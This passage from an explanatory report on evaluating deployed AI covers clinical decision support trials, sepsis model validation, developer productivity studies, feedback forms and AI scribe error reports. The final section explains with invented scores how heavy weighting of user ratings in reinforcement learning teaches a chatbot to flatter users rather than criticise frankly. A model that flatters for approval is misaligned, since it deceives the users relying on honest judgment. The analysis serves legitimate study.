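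The result depends on the weights. With equal weights, the four rows average −10, which makes the tool look harmful. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that a deployer may need one weighted score to make a decision, but they treat that score as a step in reporting, because "aggregation is itself a form of concealment".

### What would have happened anyway

A before-and-after difference includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Suppose the city moved its claim forms online in the same year, and so did a neighbouring city without the tool. In the neighbouring city, the share of claimants paid within two weeks rose from 80% to 88%. If the first city would have improved by the same amount without the tool, then the tool added only 2 points for the 9,500 claimants with no review. The 440 lost 88 points rather than 80, because they too would have benefited from the online forms.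 The apparent average gain for claimants is then a loss of about 2 points, since (9,500 × 2 − 440 × 88) ÷ 9,940 ≈ −2.

The calculation depends on the assumption that the two cities would otherwise have changed alike. If the first city bought the tool after an unusually bad year, for example, the city would probably have recovered somewhat without it.

Mondal and Bhardwaj allow two choices for the "before" state. One is what the person could do before ever using the system, which is the right baseline for measuring lasting changes, such as caseworkers losing skill. The other is what the person could do unaided at the time the "after" state is measured, which isolates the system's immediate help. They also recommend comparing people working alone, the AI working alone and the two together. The agency could use this comparison to check whether caseworkers add anything to the flags or simply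 follow them.

Mondal and Bhardwaj want the people, goals, indicators and comparisons registered before deployment, so that evaluators can't switch to a more flattering measure once the results are in. They admit that all this is expensive and propose using simulated users to predict long-term effects more quickly. They would first calibrate the simulated users against data from real deployments, because these users may have the same blind spots as the AI under test. Simulation would still leave a need for some fieldwork, but less of it.

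### From a worry to a monitoring plan

Even with a definition and a formula, someone has to decide who will do the work and in what order. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) sets out six stages: Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend. Each stage results in a written product that the next stage uses. The paper's example is a chatbot for schools.

In the first stage, school leaders, teachers and communities describe what they expect from the chatbot and what worries them. One worry is that teachers and students might defer to the chatbot instead of using their own judgment. Evaluators name this concept over-reliance and record it in a context brief. They use the brief to write a design plan that specifies what to observe, such as how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against the required learning outcomes. The plan should also include any comparison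 groups, because they are hard to add later.

The third stage is the trial, which follows an execution plan. Teachers from different schools, with different levels of experience, use the chatbot while automated tests run. Evaluators can recruit extra people who don't use AI, since the system may affect them too. Analysts then score the transcripts and other raw results and write a findings report. In the fifth stage, evaluators discuss the findings with the people who raised the concerns and write a plain-language brief for decision-makers. The last product is a monitoring plan that covers the district, the school, the classroom and the individual. The monitoring results then go into a new context brief.

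The main advantage of this chain is that anyone can trace a number in the final report to a concern that someone raised at the start. If patients and nurses had helped write a context brief for the health-risk algorithm, they might have included unmet need, and an evaluator would then have had to justify using cost to measure it. The school example is only an illustration, though, and doesn't include results from a completed evaluation. Schwartz and colleagues also acknowledge that the process is slower and more expensive than automated tests and may be beyond the capacity of many individual teams. Whoever decides whom to invite to the first stage also has considerable influence over what the evaluation measures.

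### Who may state the purpose

Under the EU AI Act, the provider defines a system's intended purpose, including the specific context and conditions of use, in its instructions, sales statements and technical documents. This gives regulators a written text to hold the provider to, and the provider does not have to answer for uses it never offered. Because sales statements count, a salesperson's promise that the benefits tool will reduce wrong payments could become part of its purpose. A careful provider could avoid this by promising only that the tool will flag claims likely to contain a fault, which it does very well.

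A deployer can write a more useful purpose into the contract, but may put its own interests first. A benefits agency under pressure to cut spending might count only overpayments, so a tool that never found an underpaid claimant would still look successful.

In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) would give the decision to the people a system affects, at least for projects that claim to serve the social good. They rely on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges a policy by whether it gives people real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value. They argue that a net gain in total welfare isn't a sufficient test because it can hide serious losses for a minority, as the +6 average did. Affected people don't all agree, and Bondi and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators have to reconcile their viewpoints. For example, claimants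 who are owed more than they receive might welcome extra reviews that other claimants dread.

Since general-purpose models have no single function, some developers instead publish a description of how a model should behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as a "formal framework for model behavior". It announced a revision on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

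The Spec leaves the purpose of any particular use largely to others. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A chain of command settles conflicts between instructions. Care covers affected people and includes attending to their circumstances, but they don't give the model instructions. If a caseworker used a chatbot to draft a letter refusing a claim, the caseworker and the company that built the application would determine the letter's purpose, and the claimant would have to rely on the model's care.

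Evaluators could still derive measurable purposes from the Spec. For example, as part of human agency, OpenAI wants to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which resembles capability in the utility formula. A researcher could test whether people who used a chatbot to fill in one benefit form could complete the next one without it. A user who only wanted the first form finished might not care about learning to do this, so a model could do well on faithfulness to intent and badly on human agency.

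The Spec may not provide enough detail for such a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples because several considerations already point to the same answer, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. People scoring a model's answers need guidance in exactly those cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in the German trade press, notes that the Spec describes intended behaviour and quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The article concludes that customers can find out how closely a model follows the Spec only by using the model.

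### When the parties disagree about the purpose

Some disputes about purpose disappear once the parties agree on a definition, but others are real conflicts of interest. Wallach and colleagues' distinction between definitions and instruments helps to tell them apart. If the agency and the claimants agree that needless delay matters but get different totals, they can check the dates. If the agency cares about money recovered and claimants care about being paid on time, a better query won't resolve their disagreement.

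The first benefits tool is an easy case because it made both results worse. The agency and the claimants can agree to stop using it without agreeing on what matters most.

The rival tool, which ignores missing signatures, is harder to judge. In 500 reviews a year it would find 200 wrong payments and needlessly delay 300 people. That is more than twice as many wrong payments as the agency found in the year before it used any tool, but also 90 more needless delays. Supporters could point out that needless delays per wrong payment found would fall from 2.3 to 1.5. Claimants could reply that a better ratio doesn't help anyone pay rent while they wait.

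The developers of the health-risk algorithm dealt with a similar conflict by combining health and cost in one index, a practical compromise that removed most of the measured bias. But the index's weights determine how much illness counts against how much money, and patients can't easily challenge weights they can't see. The benefits agency could instead keep its two results separate and set a limit for each before buying a tool. For example, it could require a tool to do no worse on either than the agency did in the year before it used any tool, when it found 90 wrong payments and needlessly delayed 210 people. The rival tool would fail as it stands, but it might pass if the agency used it for fewer reviews. If 40% of its flags still led to a corrected payment, 350 reviews would find 140 wrong payments and needlessly delay 210 people, which would meet both limits.

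## Measuring outcomes where the system is used

To learn whether a tool meets its limits for wrong payments and needless delays, the benefits agency has to measure results where caseworkers use it. It has four main ways to do so. It can validate the tool on local data by checking the flags against its own claims, perhaps in a shadow trial, where the tool runs on new claims but caseworkers don't see the flags. It can stage the rollout, so that some teams get the tool months before others. It can run a randomised trial, randomly assigning caseworkers to work with or without the tool. And it can follow claimants and caseworkers for longer than most studies last.

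| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation on local data | How accurate the outputs are for this agency's cases | Whether staff act on the outputs and whether anyone benefits | Access to the tool, and cases with trustworthy answers |
| Staged rollout with a comparison group | Whether results improve more in teams with the tool | Whether those teams would have improved anyway | Some teams wait, and someone collects the same data from all of them |
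| Randomised trial | Whether the tool caused the difference | Small or rare effects, other settings and later versions | Many cases, and staff to track what happens in each |
| Long follow-up | Whether gains last and whether slow harms appear | The cause, if no comparison group remains | Years of contact with people, while the tool goes out of date |

### A randomised trial in Kenyan clinics

Researchers have twice studied AI Consult, a clinical tool, in use with real patients. Penda Health uses it in clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training see patients of all ages. As an officer completes each part of the notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks them in the background. The tool shows green for no concern, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one, and the officer makes all the decisions.

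The more recent study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, is a randomised trial at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The trial randomised officers rather than patients, because an officer who had read the tool's advice about one patient might apply it to the next. Fifty-two officers got the tool and 51 did not. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had suffered a treatment failure, which could be a return with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

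Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group, while another had 401 in the control group and 1,088 in the AI group. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, though the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool.

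The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. A fall from 2% to 1% needs about 2,300 patients per group, and a fall from 2% to 1.5% needs about 10,800. Real trials need more, because some patients drop out and patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

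The tool improved the notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the panel would agree with the recorded diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. But reviewers can judge only what an officer wrote down, and the tool prompts officers to write more. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, and officers prescribed antibiotics correctly about as often. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

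Officers often didn't take the advice, which may partly explain the weak effect on patients. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and not at all in 23.2%. The trial also began four days after an earlier rollout at the same clinics ended, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from the tool.

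### The earlier study and the clinicians' ratings

That rollout had produced more encouraging results. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who didn't. It reports 39,849 visits in total, although the two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and the researchers work for OpenAI, Penda or Nairobi County.

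OpenAI also selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to judge a random sample of 5,666 visits by reading the notes. The physicians didn't know that the study involved an AI tool. In the main period, from 1 March, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. These figures imply the approximate error rates below.

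| Measure | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic error | about 35% | about 29% |
| Visits with a treatment error | about 57% | about 49% |
| Patients not feeling better at the follow-up call | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Patients who made an unplanned return visit to Penda | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| AI responses that clinicians rated | – | 12.5% of 155,450 |
| Favourable ratings, as a share of all ratings | – | 94.5% |
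| Surveyed clinicians who said the tool improved their care | – | 100% (36 of 57 replied) |

The differences in patient outcomes could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call eight days after the visit. The error rates are uncertain too, because two physicians judging the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict. GPT-4.1's ratings, made with the same instructions, showed a larger fall in treatment errors (21.5%) than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain this, since the clinicians had been writing notes for a language model to check.

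The tool's very high ratings are limited evidence that it helped patients. Clinicians left seven in eight responses unrated, and those who gave a thumbs up could not yet know whether the patient would recover. Clinicians might also have approved of advice without following it. Physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where clinicians had the tool. One officer, Vyonne Njeri, told Michigan Public that the recommendations were seldom wrong but helped her only about half the time. The ratings were more useful for spotting a faulty version. The share of thumbs down was about 13% in the first two weeks, when Penda was still revising the model's instructions, and 4% to 7% after that.

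Patients' behaviour can also mislead. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). A clinic that treated outside visits as a sign of poor care would therefore have rated the inappropriate prescribing as better.

### How Penda got clinicians to use the tool

The first version of Penda's tool, released in February 2024, required clinicians to click a button for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version ran automatically. Testers found that clinicians waited after each entry in case a warning was coming, so Penda added a green tick to show that the check had finished. Penda also made the tool less strict about incomplete patient histories, which had been triggering too many red alerts. Once the tool was in live use, staff who shadowed clinicians noticed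 that it had become slow, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

Clinicians still ignored many alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last check of some part of the notes still showed a critical concern. The tool also ran silently for clinicians who didn't have access, so Penda could compare the two groups. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both. From March, Penda appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how their rates compared with their peers'. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

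Treatment errors fell by only 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, and by 12.7% in the main period. The study thus measured the combined effect of the software and a management campaign. In the later trial, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain why it changed so little for patients. A hospital that bought the software without the coaching might benefit less than the 2025 error rates suggest.

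### Epic's sepsis model on local patients

Local validation costs less than a trial and can reveal a bad target before anyone studies patient outcomes. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others tested the model on almost 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model flagged nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

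The researchers traced the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis, which identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by that standard if it recognises patients whom doctors are already treating. A later test, summarised in 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*, supports this explanation. The model's AUROC was 0.87 for scores from the whole hospital stay but 0.47 for scores from before the first sign of treatment, when a warning would be most useful.

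Epic released a new version in August 2022 that used an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and let hospitals adjust the model using data from their own past patients. Epic had begun work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, so the criticism can't have been the only reason for the change.

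The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. The new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when calculated only from scores before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

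The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. Michigan also had to exclude 30% of its sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before they had the blood count the model needs for a dependable score. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original version of the model.

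Hospitals use the model to reduce deaths from sepsis, but Wong and colleagues did not test whether it does. The result of a validation also depends on how the disease is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports an AUROC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 for the same model under three accepted definitions.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

People can misjudge even their own speed, which is much easier to measure than a patient's recovery. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers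 expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

In a survey, these programmers would have reported a substantial gain, and adding more participants would not have corrected the error if they had misjudged the effect in the same way. The same caution applies to Penda's survey, in which every clinician who replied said that the tool had improved care. The clinicians may well have been right, but the physicians' reviews are much better evidence that care improved.

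METR's finding of a 19% slowdown applied to a narrow setting. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 96 Google engineers on one complex task, and estimates that AI saved about 21% of their time, though with a wide margin of error. Most of METR's participants also used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old, so the slowdown is weak evidence of what today's tools do.

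METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 to keep up with the technology. It had 57 programmers and over 800 tasks, according to *93% of developers use AI coding tools*, a blog post about the results. Programmers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown. METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because more programmers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If those people and tasks gained most from AI, the experiment would understate the gain. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR says it thinks programmers were probably getting a bigger speed-up by early 2026 than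 a year before. METR calls its data very weak evidence of how much bigger.

A programmer who gives up paid work to avoid coding without AI provides stronger evidence that AI helps than one who clicks a thumbs up. But the programmers in the first study might have made the same choice, even though they were slower with AI.

Penda may face a similar problem with comparison groups. After the 2025 study, Korom told TIME that Penda probably wouldn't want its clinicians to be completely without the tool. An agency is therefore most likely to get a fair comparison before its staff come to depend on a system.

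### Following people for longer

The Penda trial followed patients for 14 days, which is enough to see whether a fever has gone but not whether better treatment of high blood pressure prevents a stroke. Effects on clinicians can also take time to appear. Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on automated advice could erode clinicians' skills. The 2025 study has so far found signs of improvement instead. The share of visits in which the tool's first check of some part of the notes came up red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it. This suggests that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before it pointed them out. However, this measure relies on the tool's own standard and was taken while they still had the tool. To see whether the skill lasts, evaluators would have to switch the tool off for a time and have physicians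 review the clinicians' unaided work.

The longer a study runs, the more people drop out and the older the model becomes. GPT-4o was already old when the trial results appeared in 2026. One compromise is to follow a small group for years while repeating short comparisons for each new version. The long study would measure slow effects on skills and health, and the short ones would test whether the current version still helps.

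### Detecting drift when answers come late

A system that worked at launch may later stop working because of drift. The inputs can change, as when the city redesigns its claim form and applicants start leaving a different box empty. How inputs relate to outcomes can also change. If the city raised the income limit for a benefit, a claim that was incorrect before might now be correct at the same income. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists new laboratory equipment, coding habits and patient demographics among the causes of drift in hospitals, and adds that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

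The agency can look for changes in inputs and flags before it knows any outcomes. Suppose it receives about 830 claims a month and the tool normally flags 5% of them, or about 42. If only chance affects the monthly count, it should fall between 29 and 54 in about 19 months out of 20. A count of 70 would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't show whether the tool had become less accurate or more claims really had faults. A problem that leaves the count unchanged is harder to notice. After the rise in the income limit, the claims might look the same and the tool might flag as many as before, but for the wrong reasons.

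To catch that, the agency needs some correct answers early. Each month it could review 50 randomly chosen claims, flagged or not, after paying them so that nobody waits for money. If 4% of payments are wrong, each month's sample would contain about two errors, so the agency would have to combine several months to see a trend. It could also store every prediction and score it once the outcome is known, an approach that *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* borrows from fields such as economic forecasting. Simple cases probably settle first, so the agency should compare January's claims after six weeks with December's after six weeks, rather than with all of December's results.

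When a model helps doctors prevent the outcome it predicts, it can appear to have drifted, or become less accurate. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis without early treatment, and doctors prevent 20 of those cases. The records will show 20 correct warnings instead of 40. Conversely, if doctors stop treating patients who are predicted to die, more of those patients will die and the predictions will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can harm patients in this way and still score well after deployment.

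One solution is to withhold the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the model, because the patients without it may get worse care. A hospital could instead track deaths from sepsis. Tracking deaths is closer to the model's purpose than any accuracy score, but deaths also depend on staffing and on how ill patients are when they arrive, so a rise would not prove the model was at fault.

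## Ratings and comments from users

A feedback button stays in a product for as long as people use it, whereas a field study ends after weeks or months. The button costs little to run and can reveal problems that nobody planned to study. But it collects responses only from people who choose to press it, usually before they know how things turned out.

### What each channel records

Suppose the developer of the benefits tool puts thumbs up and thumbs down buttons next to each flag. A caseworker who reviews a claim and finds a missing signature would probably give a thumbs up, because the flag was right. If every caseworker did this, 400 of the first year's 500 flags (80%) would get a thumbs up, even though only 60 of those reviews changed a payment.

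A menu of reasons could reveal the problem, but only if its designers thought to include the right reason. Caseworkers who could choose only "inaccurate" or "irrelevant" would have no good way to report that a flag was correct but the fault was trivial. They could have chosen "fault found, payment unchanged" 340 times if the menu had offered it.

| Channel | What it records | What it can show about function | What it leaves unclear |
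|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Approval at that moment | That something pleased or annoyed the user | The reason, and anything that happens later |
| Menu of reasons | The type of problem, in the developer's words | How often a known failure occurs among those who respond | Problems the developer didn't think of |
| Free text | The user's own account | Unexpected failures and their consequences | How common the problem is |
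| Edits | The difference between the output and what the user kept | How much work the system left for the user | Whether the user was fixing an error or changing the style |
| Abandoned tasks | The point where the user stopped | Steps that may be getting in the way | Whether the user gave up or already had what they needed |

Edits and abandoned tasks can reveal problems even when users don't give feedback. If a doctor deletes a wrong dose from an AI-written note, the deletion is useful evidence whether or not she reports the error. But errors she overlooks, which may be the most dangerous, don't show up in feedback, edits or abandoned tasks.

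Penda's clinicians rated advice immediately. The benefits agency could instead ask caseworkers to rate each flag after the claim is settled, although fewer of them might do so.

### Common defects in feedback forms

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* reports a study by Alisa Frik and Julia Bernd of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and two eBay employees. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features. Eight had no feedback channel for those features, and the researchers compared the other 32, which included ChatGPT, Google Search and six eBay features. Then 24 experts at eBay, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each assessed the feedback forms of three products. Finally, 13 eBay buyers and sellers tried a mock-up of a new form while imagining a problem, such as a biased or inaccurate response.

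Some feedback buttons appeared only when the user hovered over the output or held a finger on it. Some products had a form on their website but not in their mobile version. Menus always covered output quality but only sometimes mentioned bias or harm. A few options, such as "overactive refusal" or "being lazy", were hard to understand. Most products didn't explain who would see the feedback or what would happen to it. Some sent the vote before showing a privacy notice.

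Testers easily found the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons when they imagined an unhelpful answer. Some of those who imagined serious harm saw the buttons as a simple vote and looked for another way to report the harm. A developer who receives few thumbs-down ratings therefore can't assume that nothing serious has happened. Testers also disagreed about whether the buttons rated one answer or the whole feature, so a total may mix the two kinds of ratings.

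Frik and colleagues recommend clearly visible thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside the output, with a label such as "Share feedback". After voting, users should see six to eight short reasons and be able to choose several or write more. These details should be optional, since a vote alone is better than no feedback. Companies should keep options about bias and harm even if people rarely use them, and provide a separate "Report a problem" route. They should also explain what data they collect with the feedback, confirm that it has arrived and give people a few seconds to withdraw it.

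These changes would probably make feedback easier to give, but the suggested form is still mostly about output. Its guidelines for negative feedback list accuracy, relevance, bias, technical failures and legal concerns. Time savings and usefulness, which are closer to whether the system does its job, appear only on the list for positive feedback. A seller whose AI-written description was accurate but attracted no buyers would have to explain that in the text box. The format also has users give feedback separately. A critical analysis of ChatGPT's feedback features by Ned Cooper and Alexandra Zafiroglu, which the study cites, found that those features encourage quick comments on performance and discourage discussion among users.

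eBay funded the work and reviewed the paper before publication, though researchers from outside the company ran the user tests. A bigger limitation is that interviews about a mock-up can't show whether more people would respond in practice, or whether developers would fix more problems as a result. eBay plans to adopt a version of the form, so it could find out.

### What doctors wrote about an AI scribe

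An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines comments from doctors at a large US hospital system. The doctors had chosen to use a scribe from the company Abridge and could comment on each note in the app. Jessica Dai, the lead author, had also led the proposal for aggregated individual reporting, and the study was an early attempt to apply it.

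From June 2024 to October 2025, 470 physicians used the scribe in 50,123 encounters. Only 55 of them left comments. They wrote 467 in total, or one for every 107 encounters, and one physician wrote 151 of these, almost a third.

The researchers used a language model called Sentence-BERT to turn each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used BERTopic to group comments with similar numbers. The first run left 148 comments in a miscellaneous group, although some clearly described safety problems. The researchers then read through the groups and removed those that were mostly praise, sentence fragments or matters unrelated to safety, a total of 77 comments. A second run on the remaining 390 produced clearer groups.

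| Subject of the comments | Number | Share of the 390 |
|---|---|---|
| Medication names, doses and instructions | 72 | 18.5% |
| Sleep medicine, such as missing symptoms or clinic phone numbers | 67 | 17.2% |
| Wording, and patients' names or pronouns | 61 | 15.6% |
| Missing parts of discussions, such as the risks of surgery | 59 | 15.1% |
| Statements or conditions attributed to the wrong person | 37 | 9.5% |
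| Formatting and organisation | 34 | 8.7% |
| Missing or misplaced details in the assessment and plan | 32 | 8.2% |
| Missing, wrong or invented details in the history or plan | 28 | 7.2% |

The medication comments describe misspelled drug names, wrong doses and too little detail about how to taper a medicine. Other doctors reported that the scribe had recorded conditions the patient didn't have. Errors like these could harm a patient if a doctor signed the note without noticing, but the comments don't show how often that happened. Some of the 390 comments are only about formatting, so not all of them describe safety problems.

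### Why the counts are not error rates

The 72 medication comments alone are not enough to establish how often the scribe makes medication errors, because doctors can correct a note without telling anyone. Assuming each comment describes one real error, the error rate across the 50,123 encounters would be 0.14% if doctors reported every error, about 0.3% if they reported half, and about 7% if they reported one in 50.

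Comparing groups of comments is also risky. The sleep medicine group seems to exist largely because one sleep specialist wrote many comments. Those comments show that the scribe had problems in that specialist's consultations, but not that it is worse at sleep medicine than at cardiology, where the doctors may just not have commented.

Dai and colleagues kept no more than ten comments from each physician to limit the influence of prolific writers. The limit affected only five physicians but cut the total from 390 comments to 101, which implies that those five had written about 340. The sleep group shrank but didn't disappear, and the researchers judged that the limit had not made the groups clearer. The medication group still held 21 of the 101 comments, about the same share as before, so it probably doesn't reflect one doctor's preoccupation. Statistical methods can correct for uneven reporting,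 but they need information from outside the comments.

A survey of all AI scribe users in the hospital system, including users of other vendors' products, drew 428 responses from 279 physicians, and these were more mixed. Some physicians again described invented diagnoses and wrongly recorded immunisations. Others said the notes were accurate, needed little editing and let them concentrate on the patient. The last point concerns what the scribe is meant to do, and physicians are unlikely to mention it in a comment box attached to a single note. The results depended on who chose to reply, and only 50 of the 279 physicians used Abridge.

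### Following a comment to its outcome

The hospital study analysed comments in bulk to find out what kinds of error occur. A developer can also treat each comment as a fault report. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how Canvas Medical, a maker of medical records software, did this with Hyperscribe. Hyperscribe turns the audio of a consultation into specific changes to the patient's record, such as a new diagnosis or prescription. Clinicians left 107 comments between September and December 2025, and the company linked each one to an internal investigation record.

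Hyperscribe transcribes the audio, extracts instructions, fills in their details and turns them into changes to the record. It can log every stage, so engineers can see where an error began. One clinician wrote that the system had recorded a patient's account of her father's psychiatric problems as her own. The engineers traced this to vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote the instructions to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and switched to a transcription service that was better at recognising speakers. Only two more comments mentioned the problem afterwards.

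One clear comment can be enough for this kind of investigation to find a fault, even if nobody knows the reporting rate or how many other patients the fault affected.

Canvas used six categories for the outcome of an investigation. The published results list 19 outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning | Times listed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer education | The system worked as designed, but the clinician expected something else | 7 |
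| Improvement made | Engineers changed the instructions or the code | 6 |
| Customisation request | An organisation needs its own settings | 4 |
| Feature request | The clinician wants something the system can't yet do | 2 |
| Customer input requested | The comment is unclear, so staff ask the clinician | 0 |
| Investigation issue created | A complex fault needs longer research | 0 |

Of the 107 comments, 81 contained no praise and presumably needed an answer, and the published outcomes cover at most about a quarter of those 81. The paper's example of a complex fault is contamination of data between patients, with an unclear cause. One comment like that deserves more attention than a dozen about notes being too brief, and it would be useful to know what the investigation found.

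"Customer education" is sometimes a fair answer to a complaint, but it can also be used to dismiss complaints. In the paper's example, a clinician expected the system to fill in a field automatically, but it needed a manual trigger. If many clinicians expect the same thing, the design may be at fault even though the software works as intended.

Comments reporting errors fell from 79% of the total in September to 30% in December, while positive observations rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that the process improves the system, and the fixes they describe make that plausible. But the percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December, and dissatisfied clinicians may have stopped commenting. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Canvas.

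In a separate test, the team compared seven versions of Hyperscribe using scoring guides that clinicians wrote for 823 cases. The median score stayed at 83% to 84% through the first four versions, despite changes to instructions and data structures. It rose to about 95% with the fifth, which used newer underlying models. The team concludes that better models contributed more than its own engineering. The test couldn't have shown that clinicians were unable to stop a recording once they had paused it. The team learned this from users' comments and redesigned the controls.

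### When ratings become a training target

Chatbot developers can also use ratings to change the model directly. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users would like it. The developer decides how much weight each signal gets.

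Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Score for accuracy and helpfulness | Score based on user ratings | Total with 10% weight on ratings | Total with 50% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank criticism | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flattery | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The model learns to criticise in the first case and to flatter in the second, although the answers and the users' tastes are the same in both. With these scores, flattery gets the higher total once ratings make up more than 37.5% of it. A developer who increases the weight on ratings might see approval rise and assume the model has become more helpful.

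### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

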